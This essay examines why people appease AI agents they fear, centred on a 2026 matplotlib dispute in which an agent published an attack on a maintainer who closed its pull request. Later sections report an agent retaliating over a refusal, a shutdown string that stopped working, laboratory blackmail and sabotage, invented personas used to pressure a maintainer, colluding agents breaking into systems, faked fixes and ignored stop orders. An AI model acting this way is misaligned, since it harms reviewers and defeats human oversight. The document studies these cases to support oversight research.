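# How people appease AI agents they fear, and what that does to oversight

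## What counts as appeasing an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as submitting code, sending messages or publishing text. People whose work includes refusing or correcting agents are sometimes more lenient with them because they expect the agent, or whoever runs it, to retaliate. This is appeasement, which means changing one's own conduct to make expected retaliation less likely or less severe. Retaliation is harm that comes to a person because they refused, corrected or reported the agent.

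Agents that run on language models have two parts, a model and a harness, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The harness is ordinary code that repeatedly calls the model, runs tools and feeds the results back in, so that no person has to step in between actions. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent running and is answerable for it. An agent's account on a public website may not identify its operator, so someone who refuses the agent may not know whom, if anyone, they might anger.

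### Oversight and an ordinary refusal

Oversight means checking an agent's conduct and acting on what one finds. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on monitoring what a system does and intervening when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Intervention can be mundane. A reviewer is anyone whose job includes refusing, correcting, reporting or stopping an agent, whether a hospital's safety officer or a volunteer.

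The everyday case comes from open-source software, where outsiders propose changes by opening pull requests and a maintainer, often a volunteer, accepts or closes them. Many of these pull requests now involve AI. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal emulator library, estimates in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that about 80% of those it receives do.

Closing a pull request is usually quick and often done without explanation. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, collected 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had flagged as "slop", or low-value machine-generated work. About 98% were closed without being merged, half of those within about six hours. In 439 cases the maintainer gave no reason, which was more common than any single stated reason. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*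 (2025), 64.1% of rejected agent-assisted pull requests were closed without explanation.

Trouble after a refusal is uncommon. Only 4.1% of the contributors in the slop sample protested, with responses ranging from questioning the decision to lashing out at the maintainer. This figure doesn't estimate how often agents retaliate, because the sample also includes people who submitted AI output under their own names. But a refusal can go much worse. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes how an agent of unknown ownership published an attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, after a routine closure of its pull request.

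The expectation of such an attack would damage the overseer's intentions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change what the system does, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and intentions that fit the role. A worried maintainer still has the close button, understands the code and can click. The paper counts an unattractive option as a real one, so the maintainer keeps the power to act. But the maintainer now has a private stake in the agent's reaction alongside a duty to the project, and this weakens the fourth condition. Gaube and colleagues identify the same weakness in practical terms, listing the overseer's willingness to act and the harm to their reputation from acting among the preconditions for intervening.

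Some kinds of appeasement do more damage than others. A maintainer who spends an evening writing four friendly paragraphs of refusal still keeps the code out. Approving code they would otherwise have rejected puts bad code into the project.

### Three tests

A piece of conduct counts as appeasement only if it passes tests of expectation, difference and purpose.

A person who appeases an AI agent **expects harm** from the agent or its operator. The expectation can be wrong, and the feared party need not even exist. The psychiatric review *Clinical Correlates of Compliance, Appeasement and Resistance in Command Hallucinations* describes how some people who hear commanding voices appease them by obeying milder commands to avoid or soften worse ones. One study in the review covered 12 voices that issued severe commands. Ten of these also issued mild commands, which the hearers obeyed at least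 occasionally in every case. Whether agents retaliate and whether people appease them are therefore separate questions that need separate evidence.

To count as appeasement, the feared harm has to come from the agent. Suppose a reviewer approves an agent's work without checking it properly because the employer measures throughput and each override lowers the figure. That reviewer is afraid of a manager, so the approval doesn't count as appeasing the agent. It is still a real problem, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes among its design principles that overriding a system should not harm the career of the person who does it.

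A person appeases an agent only if they act differently from how they otherwise would have. A maintainer who says nothing about an account they would normally have reported may well be appeasing the agent, but writing it four paragraphs isn't appeasement if the maintainer writes four paragraphs to everybody. The difference can be in a decision, wording, timing or an omission, as long as it affects how the person treats the agent. Taking a home address off a website before closing a pull request is therefore self-protection and not a concession.

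Acting differently toward an agent counts as appeasement only if the person means to reduce the harm they expect from it. A maintainer who expects an attack might write at unusual length because the case raises a policy question worth settling in public. This isn't appeasement, even though the maintainer expects harm and acts differently.

Purpose is the hardest of the three tests to apply, and research on abusive relationships shows why. In *Understanding Resistance Among Survivors of Domestic Violence and Abuse*, women in the United Kingdom described obeying demands, staying silent and over-complying to avoid abuse. One explained that silence "suppresses his anger", which meets all three tests. But several had dropped hobbies, some consciously to avoid conflict and others as a subconscious side effect of constant attention to keeping a partner content. A strategy can thus become a habit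 that the person no longer experiences as a strategy. It still seems right to call the habit appeasement as long as the expected harm sustains it, though the person may sincerely deny that motive. The comparison applies only to the form of the behavior, because a maintainer's exposure to a stranger's software is nothing like life with a violent partner.

### One refusal, five possible motives

A maintainer might close an agent's pull request with a four-paragraph message that thanks the agent for its effort, praises the speed measurements, sets out the project's contribution rules with links, apologises for the disappointment and invites another attempt. This is over-explaining, because the message gives far more justification than a closure requires. By contrast, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) quotes a real refusal in which the maintainer said "sorry", admitted not knowing what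 the submission was, and added that "it doesn't look like it belongs in our repo".

Appeasement would explain the maintainer's gentle message. In that case, the maintainer has read about the matplotlib attack, imagines being the target of a similar post, and hopes that a gentle message will give the agent less to use against them. Someone with any of four other motives would write the same message.

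The maintainer may simply be courteous by habit, though people often don't bring that habit to AI. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified 250,000 conversations by tone and found that users were blunt in 81.5%, polite in 5.6% and deferential in 0.4%. In those conversations, however, the AI was a helper, whereas a pull request is public and the other party may be human. In a discussion reported in Wasser's *When the Human Disappears* (2026), maintainers said they often cannot tell. One had pressed a contributor whose work looked like AI output, then found that the contributor was a person. After an embarrassment like that, being kind to every account is a reasonable precaution against mistreating a human newcomer. Users who are polite to chatbots also have reasons that involve no threat, such as wanting better answers or not wanting to grow rude, which respondents mentioned in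 Scripps News' *Most office workers say please and thank you to AI*.

Trust in an agent's competence differs from fear because it can lead people to yield to the agent's supposed authority when nothing threatens them. A maintainer who half suspects that the agent understands the code better will refuse tentatively, give many reasons, and leave room to reconsider. In the experiments of *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), the mere presence of an AI prediction led some participants to give up a guaranteed reward. They faced no social pressure, had no strategic incentive to give it up, and had no information about whether the AI predicted well.

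Fatigue more naturally produces silence than a long message. Raskin and colleagues suggest it as one explanation for the wordless closures in their sample, alongside a deliberate policy of not answering. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes people who approve so many requests from agents that they stop looking closely. But a tired maintainer can also paste a template, and templates are often long and kind. At Electron, a framework for desktop applications, an automated closing message tells authors who suspect an error that "we welcome you to resubmit". Because the message is automated, its kind wording doesn't show how any maintainer felt when it was sent.

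People may also appease an agent out of concern for its welfare. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 12 of 22 participants changed their behaviour in response to a chatbot named "Day". One felt like they were "being mean to someone", and another acted differently after the chatbot's messages expressed feelings. A maintainer with the same discomfort would soften a refusal for the agent's sake. Politeness alone is poor evidence of this motive. Respondents in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) rated thanking an AI assistant as the most acceptable of 20 ways of treating AI, but did not recognise a right for AI to exist.

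A person can also have several of these motives at once. A tired and courteous maintainer who has heard about the matplotlib incident may paste the template and add an extra compliment, in which case only the compliment is appeasement.

### Telling the motives apart

The outcome of a pull request doesn't show whether the reviewer was appeasing the agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 717 pull requests by AI agents. It concludes that outcomes alone are a poor guide even to the agent's performance, because some rejections stem from a project's workflow and others have no documented cause. The reviewer's motive is even harder to infer from the outcome. However, different motives do predict different behaviour once circumstances change.

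| Motive for the long, kind refusal | Same maintainer, agent known to be harmless | What should shorten the message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeasement | Shorter and plainer | Removing the threat |
| Habitual courtesy | Just as long and kind | Very little |
| Trust in competence | Just as tentative, if the agent seems as able | Seeing the agent make mistakes |
| Fatigue | The same template | A smaller queue, or a shorter template |
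| Concern for the agent's welfare | Just as gentle | Becoming convinced that the agent feels nothing |

The simplest evidence of appeasement is the motive people give. A maintainer who admits to being nice to an agent so that it would not write about them meets every test. Public records will rarely contain such an admission. Raskin and colleagues coded only the reasons that maintainers posted in pull requests, and a maintainer who feared an agent would be unlikely to say so in a thread the agent can read. Private interviews would do better, but people don't always recognize their own reactions. Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) moved their rankings closer to an AI's when it tailored its advice to their context, while their opinion of the AI showed no detectable change. A denial of fear is therefore weak evidence, but an admission is stronger if it concerns a particular agent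 and a particular harm. Some people tell pollsters that they are polite in case of a robot uprising, as in TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, but that answer concerns neither a particular agent nor a particular harm.

Comparing how one person treats threatening and harmless agents can reveal appeasement without relying on self-report. The comparison should be within one person, or at least one project, because customs vary widely between projects. Of the 439 closures without a reason, 339 came from just two software projects. Research on dogs shows how such a comparison can mislead. Ethologists had long suspected that dogs lick their noses, blink and sniff the ground to appease a threatening human. *Appeasement function of displacement behaviours?* found that dogs that did not react aggressively showed most of these behaviours at the same rate whether the human approached in a threatening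 or a neutral manner. This did not confirm an appeasement function, but it did not rule one out either, since the dogs may have found both approaches equally ambiguous. A maintainer who cannot tell which agents are dangerous might likewise appease all of them, and the comparison would show no difference. It therefore needs agents that the maintainer knows are harmless, such as one that cannot publish anything.

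Another useful test is to tell the maintainer that the account belongs to an agent. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) discusses the Threshold Model of Social Influence, which predicts that people's deliberate social responses are weaker when they believe they are dealing with an agent, while their automatic reactions remain. Ordinary courtesy should therefore stay the same or decrease when the maintainer finds out. If the maintainer instead becomes *more* accommodating, habit is a poor explanation, but fear, trust and concern for the agent's welfare all remain possible.

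The most direct way to distinguish fear from other motives is to remove the threat. The operator could come forward and disable the agent's access to a blog, or a project could post all refusals from a shared account with no individual's name on it. If the maintainer's messages then return to their usual two lines, they were probably longer because the maintainer expected harm. The shared account is a less clean test because it also hides the maintainer from human onlookers, and some over-explaining is meant for them. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must justify their decisions to other people may avoid overriding a system when they lack a good explanation. Disabling the agent's access leaves that human audience in place. Even then, habits may take a while to change, so a maintainer who still writes four-paragraph refusals a week after the threat is gone could have been appeasing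 the agent all along.

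## The matplotlib dispute of February 2026

The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer went by the name MJ Rathbun and used the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, where matplotlib is developed. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to act online from their own computers. The maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, wrote four blog posts about the dispute. Most of what is known comes from those posts, the public GitHub thread and the agent's own writing, so the main witness is the person the agent attacked.

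### A closed pull request

The dispute began with an issue, a public note describing a bug or a desired improvement. Shambaugh had noticed that matplotlib could swap one numerical routine for a faster one, and he wrote this up as a "good first issue", an easy task kept for newcomers. He explained on The Shamblog that writing the issue and running the benchmarks took longer than making the change would have, but he wanted to give a beginner a small but real job and some help with it.

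The agent submitted its pull request on 10 February, according to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*. Shambaugh closed it with a 23-word comment, noting that the account's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the issue was for human contributors. Matplotlib allows AI assistance but, as Fuqua explains in *Agentic Smack Down*, asks that a human review the code before submitting it, which rules out an agent working alone. Shambaugh adds that this person must be able to show they understand the change.

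### The attack and the apology

The agent replied on the closed pull request with a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced. It told Shambaugh to "Judge the code, not the coder" and linked to a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In the post, the agent attributed the closure to insecurity, claiming that Shambaugh had seen an AI doing his kind of work, felt threatened and lashed out to protect "his little fiefdom". The agent had also gone through his past contributions and found a 25% speed improvement that the project had accepted, which it compared with the 36% it claimed for its own.

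Shambaugh later listed the errors in a comment on The Shamblog. The 36% figure came from benchmarks he had run himself and held only for some uses of the routine on large arrays. On small arrays the new code was slower. The pull request changed 9 of the 69 places where matplotlib calls the routine. He was enforcing the project's written policy on agents, not a rule he had made up on the spot. The maintainers eventually decided that the gain depended too much on the machine to be worth having, so they would not have merged the change from anyone.

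A second post followed, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). Much of it is a work log, with a section headed "Counterattack" among notes on array functions and failed commands. One listed lesson is "Research is weaponizable". The first of the next steps is "Monitor if Scott responds or doubles down", and another is a possible appeal to the other maintainers if the "gatekeeping" continued. A maintainer reading that list would reasonably conclude that what the agent did next depended on how they responded. Whether the list influenced the agent's later actions is unknown.

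Shambaugh and another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, replied in the thread. The agent then apologised there and in a post called "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned". In a passage that the blogger DeepakNess quotes, it said it was de-escalating and would do better about reading project policies, but the attack stayed online. The maintainers locked the thread after the dispute went viral, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

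### The operator's statement

About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh reprinted on The Shamblog, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies. The operator had told it to blog often about its work, and when it reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent therefore had a blog and standing instructions to post on it before Shambaugh refused it anything.

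The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing. The Decoder reported that the operator had apologised to Shambaugh, who called the apology half-hearted.

The operator says they replied only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported that its post had been badly received. This makes the agent's apology hard to interpret, because the maintainers' patient replies, the operator's message, or the criticism from everyone else in the thread may have prompted it.

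The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, the plain-English file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It describes the agent as "a scientific programming God" and includes the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you", along with a rule against being an asshole. Nothing in it calls for attacks on anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how tame it was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" was added.

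### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh, who is well informed about the dispute, guesses there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval. He gives a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a person posing as one.

The most cited evidence is the account's activity log. Shambaugh pulled the account's GitHub records using a method sent to him by a reader, Robert Lehmann, and reported on The Shamblog that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. A person could not have stayed at a keyboard that long, so software must have produced most of the activity. But the attack took only an hour or two, and someone could have stepped in for just that part. Shambaugh acknowledged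 this in an interview with Weiss on 9 March, published as *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, though he still found the operator's account more probable than not.

The writing also makes it unlikely that the operator typed the attack. The agent researched Shambaugh and wrote two posts of roughly a thousand words each, faster than a person could have done by hand and in a style full of AI mannerisms. The operator's statement rambles, has spelling mistakes, and uses curly apostrophes where the agent's posts use straight ones. The operator could still have asked for the attack in a short message. By the operator's own account, the two normally communicated in messages of five to ten words.

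The other evidence is mixed. The agent attacked one person, apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll. But the operator is anonymous and may have invented both the statement and the SOUL.md file. Someone also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within a couple of hours of the story spreading widely, which would give a motive for staging it, although Shambaugh suspects that unconnected opportunists launched the coin.

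Some observers remained unconvinced. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* referred to "the alleged AI agent". Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's blog post *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. Outsiders will probably never see it, because the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). The 75 per cent figure may be slightly high, since the strongest evidence rules out only a human typist.

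Who had the idea for the post matters a great deal for assigning blame. It matters less to a maintainer deciding how to word a refusal, because the maintainer can't see the prompt and will be named in the post either way.

### What Shambaugh wrote back

Hoffmann had already explained in the thread why the project keeps some issues for newcomers. He also gave a reason that applies to agents' code in general: "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code." An agent can produce any number of pull requests for very little money, but a few core developers still have to read each one. Fuqua argues that a project that accepted such submissions as fast as they arrived would overwhelm its reviewers.

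Shambaugh's reply ran to more than 600 words. He opened gently, remarking that people and agents are still working out how to deal with each other, and added, "I will extend you grace and I hope you do the same." He explained that speed is one consideration among several, including review burden, trust and the health of the community, and that this issue existed to bring in new programmers. Later he described the maintainers as approachable and happy to explain their decisions. He ended by saying that matplotlib makes pictures for human eyes, so he expected it to need human judgment for a long time.

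Between these passages the reply is much firmer. He writes that closing the pull request was in line with policy, and he doesn't reopen it. He calls the blog post "a wholly inappropriate response" and says it would be so in any context, with or without a written policy. He holds whoever deployed an agent responsible for its conduct. He asks agents to stop lobbying the project about its AI policy and warns that any that do so uninvited "will be treated accordingly". He also points out that the agent could have learned that the task was not open to it just by reading the comments on the issue.

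He made one concession, writing that personal attacks like these would normally bring an immediate ban but that he would hold off "to see how this first-of-its-kind situation develops".

The reply also shows the imbalance Hoffmann described, in argument rather than code. Shambaugh says he wrote his GitHub comments and blog posts himself, "one word at a time", and he spent hours on the first post alone. The agent had produced its case against him with almost no effort.

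### Was it appeasement?

Shambaugh's reply counts as appeasement only if he expected harm from the agent or its operator and changed his behavior to reduce that harm.

The maintainer said that a ban was the normal response and then didn't impose one, so by his own account he treated this case differently. The length of his reply is weaker evidence of appeasement. He wrote 23 words before the attack and more than 600 after it, but the attack also drew a crowd and raised a question about agents' conduct that the project had not had to settle in public before. A maintainer with nothing to fear might well have written just as much.

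Shambaugh's expectations are less clear. He told Weiss that he was "never fearful at all", because he knew the rant didn't come from an unhinged person who might come after him. But in the same interview he said he wasn't sure at first whether he was dealing with an agent. His first blog post says that "the appropriate emotional response is terror", but this comes straight after "I can handle a blog post" and concerns what such agents could do to other people. Whether or not he was afraid, he did expect the agent's post to damage him. He imagined a future employer's chatbot finding it and reporting that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. That harm was already under way, and he responded by starting to draft his own account the same day. Nothing he has said indicates that he thought a ban would provoke another attack.

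The remaining question is his purpose, where the case for appeasement is weakest. On The Shamblog he wrote that the reply was "written mostly for future agents who crawl that page", to teach them how to behave and contribute usefully. The text fits this account, since much of it addresses "AI agents" in the plural, and advice about reading a project's guidelines is of little use to an agent whose pull request he had already closed. He said he withheld the ban out of curiosity. The line about grace comes closest to appeasement, because he asks for something in return in it, and the word "mostly" leaves room for a second motive.

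On the available evidence, Shambaugh wasn't appeasing the agent, and the withheld ban is better described as leniency towards something new. He is describing his own motives, and a public target of bullying has good reason not to admit that it worked, but he gave his explanation within a day or so of the attack, before he had spent weeks telling the story. The reply also supports his explanation, since someone trying to placate an agent would be unlikely to threaten consequences for the next one that complains.

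The decision that mattered most to the project didn't change, and a ban from matplotlib would not have kept the agent away from other projects, so the leniency probably did little harm.

Shambaugh was also an unusual target, so his composure is poor evidence of how a less prepared maintainer would react. He already used coding agents and had been following OpenClaw's spread. He had removed his details from data brokers and frozen his credit reports before the dispute, and he told Weiss that nobody lasts long in such a public role without "a bit of a thick skin".

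### An onlooker who would have been afraid

The clearest statement of an appeasing motive came from someone outside the dispute. In an online discussion of Shambaugh's reply, one commenter wrote that they would probably answer just as calmly and respectfully, and that they hated having to. Their reason was "fear of this thing or other unchecked bots getting more malicious over time". They thought that blocking the agent without replying would have made it more likely to come back under a new account or attack Shambaugh more viciously. They also thought a reply would at least leave a record in the agent's context, the text its model works from, that it had done something wrong.

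This commenter wants to be gentle with a particular agent to prevent a particular harm, which is the reasoning of appeasement. It would produce much the same message that Shambaugh wrote for other reasons. But the commenter was only predicting their own behaviour and had no pull request to close, and one anonymous comment can't show how common the feeling is. Others treated the idea as a joke. In a Godot game engine forum thread, *AI agent seemingly tries to shame open source developer*, someone advised maintainers not to offend Skynet and to "approve all pull request".

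The commenter's theory about the agent's memory may also be too hopeful. According to the SOUL.md file, the agent starts each session fresh and its files are its memory, so a maintainer's explanation would carry over only if the agent saved it. One apology with several possible causes also can't show whether explanations change what agents do.

The fear of being written about has some basis. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet sided with the agent, though his count was informal and some of those comments may have been jokes or written by other agents. He noticed that people tended to side with the agent when someone had linked directly to its blog, and less often when they had read his account or the whole GitHub thread. If he is right, it mattered a lot that he had the time and skill to publish his own account by the next day. If a maintainer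 had been unable to do that, most readers would have had only the agent's side of the story.

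## How people come to expect retaliation from an agent

The matplotlib agent had done nothing to the onlooker who dreaded it. Psychologists use the term "threat appraisal" for the judgement behind such a fear. Richard Lazarus, who developed the idea in the 1960s, divided it into two steps, in which people judge whether something they care about is at stake and what they can do about it. The same hostile blog post can therefore alarm one maintainer but only annoy another who has the time and the audience to answer it.

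Ronald Rogers proposed a more detailed account, protection motivation theory, in 1975 to explain when health warnings change behaviour. In his theory, people weigh how severe a harm would be, how likely it is, and whether a protective action would work. He later added whether they feel able to carry out the action. People who see a serious threat tend to protect themselves if they also see a workable response. If they see none, they are more likely to avoid the subject or deny the danger. Researchers have mostly tested the theory on health behaviour such as smoking and exercise, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy.

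### The expected cost of refusal

If q is the probability that a refusal leads to retaliation, and L is the harm that retaliation would do to the reviewer, the expected harm from refusing is q × L.

Suppose a maintainer thinks that one in 500 refused pull requests leads to a public attack that would take 40 hours to deal with. The expected loss from refusing one is then 40/500 hours, or about five minutes. If the maintainer reads about the matplotlib dispute and raises the estimate to one in 20, the expected loss becomes two hours, even though no agent has changed its behaviour. That could affect what the maintainer approves. These numbers are invented, and a real L would include harms that are hard to measure in hours, such as a damaged reputation.

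Small risks also add up. If each refusal has a one in 500 chance of provoking an attack, a maintainer who refuses 300 agents in a year has about a 45% chance of at least one attack, assuming the risks are independent.

Few people actually multiply q by L. Rogers at first multiplied severity by likelihood, but he dropped the multiplication in 1983 after experiments gave it little support. A careful reviewer would work out q × L, but a frightened one may think mostly about L, especially after reading a vivid account of retaliation against someone else.

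### What makes agents seem threatening

An agent can research a stranger and publish an attack within a couple of hours, as the matplotlib agent did, and this ability raises L. Several other features make the threat harder to manage, and a March 2026 dispute on Wikipedia involved most of them.

An account called TomWikiAssist had been writing articles, and on 6 March volunteers flagged its prose as machine-generated. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account then admitted it was an agent running on OpenClaw and Anthropic's model Claude. One editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude and makes it stop. The agent stopped posting, and another editor blocked the account. Some days later the agent answered a question on its talk page. An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. The code history suggested that the operator had changed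 the agent's code since the first attempt.

The editors therefore had no reliable way to shut the agent down. They could keep it off Wikipedia, but it still had a blog and an account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and it complained on both. Refusing a submission usually ends a reviewer's dealings with it, but not when it comes from an agent that can continue the argument elsewhere.

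An operator whose name and job are known has something to lose if the agent misbehaves, which should lower q. But reviewers often don't know who the operator is. TomWikiAssist volunteered a name for its operator, but this made things more awkward because Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing people's identities and the editors couldn't tell whether the name was right.

An agent can repeat an action with almost no effort. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* that a popular project used to receive two or three security reports a week. Some projects now receive hundreds at once, and a single report can take two to eight hours of unpaid time. James Ranson, who maintains the Trickster project, told Axios that "we're all just praying that we don't become the next target of this". Ranson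 was afraid of the flood of reports, though nobody had threatened him. Still, a maintainer who has seen such a flood knows how easily an agent could target a project repeatedly.

Finally, other agents may read what an agent publishes. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that TomWikiAssist's Moltbook post warned other agents about the string. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) has firmer evidence that agents use each other's messages. In tests described in its *Incident Report*, one agent left public instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Those agents were all working on the same challenge, though, so an attack on a maintainer would not necessarily spread the same way.

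News coverage alone can raise q. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and headlines supply examples. Mark (2026), in *BLACKMAILING HUMANS*, promised "4 Real Cases of AI Blackmailing its Creators" but then described safety tests. IBTimes UK's *You Should Be Nice to AI* (2026) warned in its headline that rudeness could make agents "panic", but its summary said that clear goals and constructive feedback matter more than politeness. Someone who reads only the headlines would come away with a higher q than someone who reads further.

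### Blackmail in the laboratory

The best-known tests are Anthropic's from 2025. In one scenario, a model handling email for a fictional company learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. In a text reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic reports that it tested 16 models from several developers and that models sometimes chose blackmail when it was necessary to pursue their goals. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments at the time.

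These tests show that models could work out a threat and make it. They are poor evidence of what happens after an ordinary refusal, because the executive was about to switch the model off and Anthropic had put the compromising material in its inbox. A maintainer who closes a pull request neither switches the agent off nor gives it compromising material. A more general objection to such experiments, summarised in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), is that a scenario built to draw out bad behaviour can show that a model is capable of it without showing how inclined the model is to do it in normal use.

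Later results suggest that threats depend heavily on training. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a simulated business competition in which Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened its rivals. Anthropic blamed training specific to business tasks and training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left both out of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. This is reassuring about that model, but a reviewer usually can't tell which model an agent runs on, let alone how its developer trained it.

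Anthropic also gave agents sharing a codebase conflicting instructions to convert it into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down and escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. Their targets were other agents, so the experiment shows how far agents may go against an obstacle, but it can't be used to estimate q for human reviewers.

### What agents have done outside the laboratory

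Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to count real incidents of scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that developers or users did not intend, and of related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. They searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deceit or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. They found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored these from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents.

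About three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, the lowest score that counted. None scored 9, and only the matplotlib dispute scored 8. Monthly incidents rose from 65 at the start to 319 at the end, while the number of posts passing the first filter grew by a factor of only 1.7. The researchers acknowledge that wider use of agents or more eager reporting could explain the rise. They also had no count of interactions in which nothing went wrong, so their figures don't show how likely an incident is, let alone retaliation.

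The paper describes roughly two dozen incidents individually, and in nearly all of them an agent overstepped its instructions without punishing anyone. One deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Another lost access to the chat service Discord and took over a second agent's account to keep posting. A coding agent faked data to make a bug look fixed and said it did this "so you'd stop being angry", which looks more like an agent appeasing a person than the reverse. In these incidents, only the matplotlib agent attacked somebody for refusing it.

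The largest incidents of 2026 were also cases of overstepping. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found each other on a secret message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and broke into real systems. Their main target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had not refused them anything. Anderson reports that the agents were after the answers to their test. OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki forum, according to MacDonald's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026).

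Neither of the following incident totals measures how often agents retaliate, though such totals can sound like a wave of attacks on people. California is suing OpenAI and alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites a much larger count from Axios but adds that most of those incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

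### Agents that met a refusal

Cases in which an agent retaliated against a person who refused it are much harder to find. In November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation, and he linked to Shambaugh's account as an example (Matias 2026).

The Wikipedia agent came closest to repeating the matplotlib attack. After the second attempt to stop it, the agent accused an editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", of harassment for using the string, and of a personal attack for asking who its operator was. The block prevented it from filing a formal complaint, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file one for it. Editors responded by removing its access to its own talk page. The agent then blogged about having been "interrogated about whether I was real enough", as quoted in 404 Media's *An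 AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

This was a weak attempt at retaliation. If anyone had pursued the complaint, it might have taken up some of the editor's time and caused some embarrassment. The agent conceded on its blog that the block itself was fair. Its operator, who called the ban an overreaction, admitted that he "might have suggested" writing about the experience, so the posts may not have been the agent's own idea.

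In AISI's tests in July 2026, one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several people, and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the pull request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI doesn't describe any attack on the maintainer afterwards and found no resulting real-world harm.

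Such behaviour was rare even in these tests. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had switched off some safety filters and left internet access open, and it isn't sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The refusal was still real, and the agent responded to it with concealment rather than retaliation.

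*AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) mentions a second-hand report of an AI that locked someone out of their company's AI system for more than 24 hours. hadad uses it as an example of an agent refusing a user in a harmful way. The incident is hard to classify, but nothing in the description suggests that the user had refused or corrected the agent first, so it doesn't count as retaliation here.

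### The threat of being left out

A business may have a milder worry, that an agent it turns away will take its customers elsewhere. Ginzburg (2026) argues in *If you block an AI agent* that an assistant unable to book a flight on one site will book it on another and never mention the first, and that if it remembers the failure, it will go straight to the competitor next time. Ginzburg adds that developers train agents on sites where tasks can be completed, so future agents may learn to ignore the sites that block them.

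Ginzburg has a commercial interest in this as the founder and chief executive of Encore AI, which builds AI agents for businesses and publishes the index he cites. For that index, Encore sent simulated assistants to more than 1,500 organisations and found that 26% blocked agents that identified themselves. That finding is not evidence that any agent later recommended a competitor.

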